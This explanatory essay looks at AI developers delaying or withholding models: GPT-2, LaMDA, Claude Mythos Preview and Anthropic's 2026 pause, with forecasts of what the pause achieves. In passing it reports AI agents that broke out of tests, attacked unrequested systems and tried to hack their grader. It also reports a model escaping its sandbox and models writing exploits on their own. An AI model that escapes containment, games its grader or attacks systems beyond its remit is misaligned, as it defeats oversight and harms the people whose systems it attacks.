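OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could write a reasonable passage on a familiar subject about half the time. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It did not mention a race. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the announcement's seven authors.

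At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and looking for misuse after each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the size and month of each release, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last one to November 5.

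| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size | What others had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | OpenAI did not know how soon others would build similar models |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented GROVER, a similar model, and held back its largest versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
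| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Other developers had released larger language models |

Rebuilding GPT-2 was fairly easy. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did most of the work on his copy in April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800, with free access to Google's chips. He planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

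Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, published their own version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, values the computing Google provided at about $50,000. On most datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI continued to withhold its model for more than two months after anyone could download this close copy.

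OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped only to limit how many would and to give people time to discuss the implications. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller ones. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule even after larger models appeared, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

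The delay did little to slow capable rivals such as NVIDIA, whose version was more than five times the size of the GPT-2 model OpenAI was withholding. It did slow people who could run a model but not build one, and these were the people OpenAI was worried about. Solaiman and colleagues thought staged release mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skills, and they found little evidence that such people were trying to misuse GPT-2. That could mean the delay worked, or that there was little to fear. When OpenAI released the full model, it again reported no strong evidence of misuse. It was also reassured by a Cornell University survey in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the half-size version. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers had disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI was being prudent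 or seeking publicity.

OpenAI also found it hard to tell how much time it was gaining. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in copying the model, because researchers usually keep results private until they publish. OpenAI described conversations with these groups as difficult, because they required talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. A company that withholds a model to slow its rivals has the same problem, and its rivals have more reason than students do to hide their progress.

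Staged release can also end sooner than the developer plans. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through its own servers in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days later.

### Google's caution about LaMDA

Google presented LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. It became much better known in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, called it sentient. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reports that Google fired him in July. People who followed the news that summer knew that Google had a chatbot that could converse very persuasively.

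At a staff meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders explained why they had not launched LaMDA. An employee asked whether this was a missed opportunity, "considering we've had LaMDA for a while", according to Entrepreneur. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that the company had to be more conservative than a small startup because of the "reputational risk". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that Google was worried about answers that sounded right but could be badly wrong. Gizmodo reported that Google's leaders also feared a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust the company's other products less.

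Google's leaders made these remarks after a competitor's success had embarrassed the company, so they had a reason to make their caution sound deliberate. Still, their explanation is plausible. People trusted Google's search engine to find correct information, so the company had more to lose than OpenAI from a chatbot that made things up. None of the reported remarks suggest that Google was trying to avoid a race, and Dean told staff that the company very much wanted to put the technology into real products.

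By February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release, Google was demonstrating Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Mollman (2023) reported that after a "demoralizing" demonstration, employees questioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the company's plans for AI and search. Chatbots still made things up, and Google still had a reputation to protect, but ChatGPT and the new Bing were now competing with its search engine. Google had been willing to wait while waiting seemed unlikely to hurt its business.

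Google may have unintentionally delayed the chatbot boom by more than Anthropic did. If Google had launched LaMDA to its enormous audience in May 2021, and people had taken to it as they later took to ChatGPT, the boom would have started 18 months earlier. That is an upper limit, because LaMDA might not have been as popular. Meta's BlenderBot flopped in 2022, and a cautious company would probably have restricted LaMDA so heavily in 2021 that it would have been dull to talk to. Google also needed time to improve the model. Rivals already knew that Google could build a chatbot, so any time its caution gained came from hiding how many people wanted one.

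### The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model. On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

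Anthropic made the decision largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills, according to its *System Card* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, without human help. Defenders need the same skills to find and fix flaws before criminals find them, so Anthropic gave them the model first.

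Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source security. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was a launch partner, so some of its staff were using the model from the beginning.

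Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview even though the public could not use the model, which it had never done before. Anthropic wrote in it that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. It was withholding the model because of a danger it thought serious but not catastrophic. It still thought catastrophic risks were low, and it did not believe the model was fitting two years of AI progress into one, which could have triggered the policy's commitment to delay. But it was less confident of this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

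Outsiders disagreed about whether the caution was justified. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, and later pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which had similar test scores, without causing a disaster. The strength of this objection depends on how similar the two models were.

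### How soon other models reached a similar level

The best early evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI asked the model to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the task in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. No one defended the simulated network, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

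AISI reported in a summary published between April 28 and May 5 that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulations. By this measure, a rival matched Mythos Preview three to four weeks after its announcement, or nine to ten weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it.

However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It then received a newer one, and in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* the models are easier to tell apart:

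| Model | Company network simulation | Second, harder simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better at the first simulation. If two equally good models finished it nine times between them, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of a split at least as uneven as six to three.

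*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is more informative because it combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch fitted a trend to leading models' scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The sceptics who saw little difference between the models had often compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

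By Epoch's central estimates, Anthropic was about four months ahead of OpenAI at writing exploits. If the trend continued, a model as far above the trend as GPT-5.5 would match Mythos Preview's April level in about August 2026, and a model exactly on the trend would match it in November. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Rivals may have matched Mythos Preview at finding software flaws before Anthropic withheld it. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's partners reported many more serious flaws after April than in 2025, but Epoch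 noted that they were also spending far more on the search.

### From a few partners to a general release

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. By then, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. It also wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough to make such a model generally available.

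On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to the unofficial website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while approved organisations can use the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5. This arrangement allowed Anthropic to release the model while withholding only some of its abilities from the public. In October the company let security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models.

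Anthropic could release most of the model's abilities because its stated worry was misuse. A company that fears hackers can block requests about hacking and sell everything else. Blocking those requests does little to prevent a race, because competitors will still respond to how good the model is at programming and research. Some of the risky requests that Fable 5 passes on look like distillation, so the safeguards also protect Anthropic against rivals that want to copy the model.

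Models with downloadable weights matter more for misuse than for the race between leading companies, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model or reliably stop people from removing its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models. The strongest, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, was roughly as good as Anthropic's models of November 2025 and February 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it in October or November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation because it had measured the gap using models released before the jump in April.

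### Comparing the three delays

| Model | Announced | First comparable model from someone else | Time to match | Developer's own next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Brown students' copy, August 2019 | About 6 months | Full release after almost 9 months |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 months | Bard demonstration after 21 months |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, by early May 2026, on one test | 3 to 4 weeks | General release of Fable 5 after 9 weeks |

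These figures depend on when rivals chose to release their models, so the longest interval, LaMDA's, does not show that it was the hardest model to build. Other companies could have released a popular chatbot before ChatGPT launched. If Tom Brown remembers correctly, Anthropic had a usable version of Claude by March 2022, which would cut LaMDA's interval to ten months. Leahy had a same-size copy of GPT-2 in less than four months but did not publish it, and other groups may have been faster.

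The comparisons also rest on different kinds of evidence. The Brown students copied GPT-2's size and method and compared how well the two models predicted text. ChatGPT did the same job as LaMDA, but nobody outside Google could properly compare them. GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview on one simulation but was behind the version that Anthropic's partners received. Comparisons with open models need similar caution because these models tend to keep pace on well-known tests but are less reliable across varied tasks, as Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out.

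None of these developers was far ahead of everyone else in ability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 before it could have learned anything from using Mythos Preview, and NVIDIA trained a larger version of GPT-2 without waiting for OpenAI's weights. Keeping the weights or the product private did little to slow organisations that could already build something similar. It did more to delay use by people who couldn't, and in Google's case it may also have delayed the discovery that there was a market.

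Even a short delay can be useful if the aim is to prevent misuse. Anthropic's partners could fix thousands of flaws in nine weeks whether or not OpenAI was catching up. But if a developer delays a model to prevent a race, its rivals' progress during the delay matters most.

### Whether an announcement spurs rivals

A developer that announces a model tells its competitors that such a model is possible. Developers vary in how much else they reveal. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and training data, and explained that it had chosen web pages by following links that Reddit users had approved of. Gokaslan and Cohen used the same method. Anthropic published hundreds of test results for Mythos Preview but described its training only in general terms, so competitors learned what performance to aim for but very little about how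 to reach it.

Withholding a model can prompt people to copy it. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they replicated GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the largest version, and that they wanted others to be able to build on their copy. They also argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and thought they had shown that it wasn't. They also published a substitute for the training data that OpenAI had kept back. By April 2023 people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

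Students who want to make a point are not typical rivals, though, and companies seem to respond more to a competitor's customers than to its abilities. Google hurried only when ChatGPT had users. OpenAI did not rush out a chatbot when Google announced LaMDA in 2021, but people who know the company say it rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot. OpenAI had much better technology by then, which may be enough to explain the difference. Or its executives may have expected Anthropic to launch soon, while Google had shown no sign of hurrying. If so, an announcement is less likely to provoke rivals when the developer says convincingly that it will not sell the model.

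Anthropic said this about Mythos Preview, but it also said it wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone eventually, and it told partners what they would pay once the free usage ran out. A competitor could reasonably conclude that a product was coming.

OpenAI's behaviour in the spring of 2026 does not settle whether the announcement had any effect. It launched GPT-5.5 the same month, too soon to have trained it in response. At most, the announcement could have changed when OpenAI launched the model or which abilities it advertised. OpenAI also had its own cybersecurity initiative, Daybreak, but Epoch AI mentions it only as another source of spending on finding flaws and does not report OpenAI's reasons for starting it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that other companies were developing similar products but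 does not attribute this to Anthropic. If the announcement did persuade a rival to spend more on training, the effect would appear in models from late 2026 or later, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of everything that had happened since.

Anthropic openly encouraged competition in one respect. It wrote in the announcement that the model's abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and that governments had an essential role in keeping that lead. A company trying to calm a race between countries is unlikely to have written this. Chinese officials reading the announcement would have learned that an American company had a powerful hacking tool, that dozens of organisations, most of them American, were using it, and that the company wanted the United States to stay ahead.

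## Anthropic's delays of November 2026 and estimates of their effect

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. The company would also try waiting two weeks before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. In 2022 Anthropic had kept a product off the market while continuing its research, but this time it restricted some of the research as well. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days.

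### What each measure holds back

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January | A training run | At least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Release | Until the filters that detect misuse improve | Sales of current models, and internal use |
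| Trial waiting period | Internal use for research that makes models more capable | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | Other internal uses, such as safety research |

Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, according to Rojas. It was moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had moved dozens in the preceding months.

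Two weeks is short, but it is much longer than the 24-hour check Anthropic ran in February before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview. For legislation, Amodei recommended an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's models since the first Claude, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So Anthropic already had a much better model than it was selling, and the postponed run is presumably for that model's successor.

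If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every month or two, as the dates of these models suggest, a 14-day wait would keep its capabilities researchers on the previous model for between a quarter and half of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would usually keep them at least one model behind.

### Amodei's reasons in 2026

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

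His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

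The November delay did not follow an actual or suspected incident of this kind at Anthropic. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its weights before it trained the next generation. He also proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules that slow capability gains until safety catches up. He presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily.

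Anthropic had held back Claude in 2022 for different reasons. According to Amodei's later account, the company was afraid of starting a race. By 2026 the race was well under way, and he was afraid of what the models might do. The 2022 decision could slow OpenAI only if OpenAI did not find out about Claude, but in 2026 Anthropic wanted rivals and lawmakers to notice the delays.

The value of a delay also depends less on whether rivals slow down than it did in 2022. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its weights harder to steal, it gains something even if every competitor carries on as before. How long the delay postpones dangerous AI is therefore only one measure of its value, though it is the relevant one for judging whether Anthropic has slowed the field.

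### Why withholding a release no longer slows the developer

Anthropic's newer models do a lot of the work of building their successors, while the Claude of 2022 could do very little of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

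A company in this position can stop selling its newest model while its researchers still use it to write code, run experiments and prepare the next training run, which is the benefit that matters most for the company's speed. Withholding the model may even help the researchers, because it frees chips that would otherwise serve customers. In the longer run the company needs revenue from customers to buy more chips, but a pause of a few months may not much affect how many it can buy.

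A pause on releases tends to widen the leader's advantage because outsiders can't use the unreleased model for their own research. The pause slows the leader only if the leader was hurrying because of competition for customers.

Anthropic's pause on releases therefore does little to slow Anthropic. It is meant to prevent misuse, and may do that well. The waiting period is more interesting than its length suggests because, unlike the pause, it addresses internal use.

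Kaplan's charts also revealed to rivals that Anthropic has a much stronger model, which withholding a release would normally conceal. OpenAI had done the same in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on its models, including an unreleased one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", though he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Companies can't agree on a common speed without revealing how fast they are going, but in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities often leads the teams to take more risks.

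### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has a computer model of how AI progress might speed up as AI does more of the research that improves it. To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without the policy.

Lifland reported results for two milestones. The earlier one, which the project calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI as good as the best people at AI research, so it can do all of it without them. The later one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, could do nearly all white-collar work.

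| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" generally | No separate estimate |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

All of these are medians, so the forecasters think the true delay is as likely to be longer as shorter. Lifland warned that the figures for 60 to 90 days are highly uncertain, and thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is probably a little too low.

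The figures for 60 to 90 days also assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, assumptions that Lifland called generous. A real rule would probably start later and apply only to significantly better models. Likewise, Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait only as an experiment. If it drops the experiment after one or two models, the delay will be much less than two weeks.

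Competition could reduce the effect further. If Anthropic waits and its rivals don't, the worldwide delay can't be longer than Anthropic's lead.

### How six weeks can shrink to a few days

Delaying the start of one training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the date on which AI becomes dangerous depends on all the research up to that point, and most of that research continues.

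Anthropic can keep using reinforcement learning to improve the models it has already pretrained. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, which can add a great deal of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss, a common measure of pretraining based on how badly a model predicts text, does not reflect this added ability at all.

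OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on the index of overall ability that Kaplan used, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

Researchers also continue smaller experiments, and what they learn can improve the postponed run. A model that starts training in January should turn out somewhat better than if it had started in November. The chips set aside for the run can presumably do other work in the meantime.

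So what Anthropic mostly loses is six weeks of help from the new model. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how little that could be:

1. Anthropic's researchers make 100 units of progress a day with the AI they have. With the AI they would have had if training had started on time, they would make 106.
2. Over six weeks, or 42 days, they fall 42 × 6 = 252 units behind.
3. Once they have the better AI, they need 252 ÷ 106 = 2.4 days to make up those units.
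4. From then on they follow the original path, about 2.4 days late.

The result depends heavily on how much the missing model would have sped up research. If it had made research 50% faster, the same calculation would give a delay of 14 days. If no research could continue without it, the delay would be the full six weeks. The estimate of two to three days therefore assumes that Anthropic can do almost as much research without the new model. That is plausible because the company already has an unreleased model from November, but it is the assumption most worth questioning.

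Rojas quotes Amodei as writing that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". This sounds quite different from Lifland's estimate, but Amodei was apparently referring to the delay to Anthropic's work on its next model, while Lifland was referring to the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The next Claude could easily come out a month late while the full automation of AI research arrives only a few days late.

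A 14-day waiting period achieves more because it applies to every new model, so researchers always work with AI that is at least two weeks old. This hardly matters while AI improves slowly, but if AI starts improving very quickly, a two-week-old version may be far behind. That is probably why the estimated delay doubles from two weeks to four between the two milestones.

### Whether the measures are too small

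Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait was hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before it could no longer stop its AI from taking control, so six waits would gain 84 days. This calculation assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but researchers would keep working with the previous model. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about four weeks is a third as long, although it is for a different milestone.

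Häggström also objected that Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but won't do so alone. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Some critics go further and want AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. Scott Alexander has argued against that position, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it.

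A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used made-up numbers to explain why Anthropic might refuse to stop. If powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping unilaterally makes a good outcome less likely. This argument assumes that the rivals would carry on regardless. If Anthropic's example changed what they or their governments did, stopping could be the better choice even with the same probabilities.

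Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American frontier companies are. That closeness is a good reason to think the delay could hurt Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the delay is long enough to make anyone much safer.

Lifland welcomed the measures but thought reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. The project would prefer a longer waiting period and limits on the computing power that companies can use for AI research.

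### China and the suspicion of publicity

Slowing down could also let China catch up. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of that lead. He opposes a general halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting its access to advanced chips. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much of Amodei's position but agrees with him on this.

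Lifland drew a different conclusion from the same lead, arguing that if making AI safe takes many years and the United States is less than a year ahead, a slowdown by the United States alone cannot last long enough, and the two countries will need an agreement.

Another suspicion is that Anthropic was mainly seeking publicity. After the September essay, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argued that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" because it protects the companies already there. Anthropic published the November essay 11 days after it first sold shares to the public, and its share price rose 15.9% that day. The rise makes the delay look less like a costly signal. However, the price was already volatile, having fallen below the original $83 only a week earlier, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

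One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Kaplan's charts, published four days later, make this more plausible because they show that Anthropic had a new model from November. They don't show when the next run would otherwise have started.

Other readers replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, and that Anthropic was making other sacrifices for the sake of caution. Moving more than 100 technical staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle than a delay is. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check what the original schedule was and whether staff observe the 14-day wait.

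### How OpenAI, Google and others responded

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei published either essay. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. OpenAI refers to a pause in September, also after an escape. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". There may have been two pauses, or one that lasted into September. Either way, OpenAI paused because its own model had misbehaved, so it was not following Anthropic's example.

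On the day the September essay was published, Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours, according to Trent. Altman then said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected this to have a downside but thought it would be worth it.

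In November, Pachocki proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and Brockman backed this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

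Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal but thought a limit based on pretraining loss would have serious weaknesses. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. If only pretraining were limited, companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also tracking finished models' overall ability, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

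The same criticism partly applies to Anthropic's own measures. Delaying pretraining while reinforcement learning continues could shift effort in the direction that worries Kaplan. Anthropic's decision to move staff away from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining should reduce this risk.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a matching delay or waiting period by December 5. Rojas noted that both had kept up frequent model updates and had had little time to respond. So far, rivals have been more willing to promise access for evaluators, or to discuss limits that would bind everyone, than to copy the delay. This is roughly what one would expect if each is worried about falling behind.

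### Why Amodei wants governments involved

Anthropic and OpenAI had disagreed about this in June. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and planned to help build the systems that would make a pause credible. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments had to set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported the objection that the industry could, in theory, stop the work itself.

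Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. If every company waits the same 60 days, none gains an advantage. Gan's race model also supports a common rule.

However, the companies may not be free to agree on such a rule. Competition law generally forbids rivals from coordinating to hold back their products. In September, Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted an exemption from US antitrust law.

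Governments can also do things that an agreement between companies could not. Amodei wants them to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. An agency could lengthen the waiting period if AI research sped up further. Only governments can negotiate with China. Amodei lists those negotiations as the last part of his plan because he expects it to be hard to verify that both sides comply.

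## What waiting cost in market position

According to NDTV, Amodei said on the February 2026 podcast that holding back Claude was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". He was a little more tentative in 2025, when he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the delay was roughly six months and that Anthropic "arguably had the opportunity" to have ChatGPT's success.

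Anthropic had no consumer product in 2022, so by waiting it gave up a chance to lead, rather than an existing lead. Amodei also has a reason to emphasize the loss, because a larger sacrifice is more convincing. But ChatGPT is far ahead of Claude with the public. It is less clear that an earlier launch would have changed this. Being behind also may not have hurt Anthropic much, since by the summer of 2026 it was reporting more revenue than OpenAI.

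### ChatGPT's lead in users

| Date | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini (at first called Bard) | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Over 30 million users | Demonstration only | Closed beta |
| Late 2023 | 100 million a week | No figure | No figure |
| Late 2025 | Nearly 900 million a week | 650 million a month | About one for every 25 Gemini users, on phones |
| February 2026 | 800–900 million a week | 200–250 million a week | Some part of about 120 million a week, shared with several other apps |
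| August to October 2026 | 1.2 billion a week (OpenAI's total) | 1 billion a month | No figure |

ChatGPT's figure for late 2025 comes from Muppidi, in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. Fortune (2026) estimated 810 million monthly users at about the same time. The two figures conflict, since an app can't have fewer monthly users than weekly users, so even the best-known numbers are approximate.

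Outsiders have to estimate Claude's audience. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) used app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that Gemini had about 25 times as many users as Claude. Applied to Google's count of 650 million, that ratio would give Claude about 26 million monthly users. This estimate is crude because many people use Claude on a computer. The February 2026 row draws on AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Hits 800M Weekly Users as AI Apps Cross 1.2 Billion Total*, which summarizes an analysis by Apoorv Agrawal.

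Gemini's billion users make Google look closer to OpenAI than it is. Gemini had about 750 million monthly users in early 2026, but Agrawal estimates that only about a third as many people used it in a given week. Airefs, a company blog, says Gemini reached a billion users on August 11, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced it in October.
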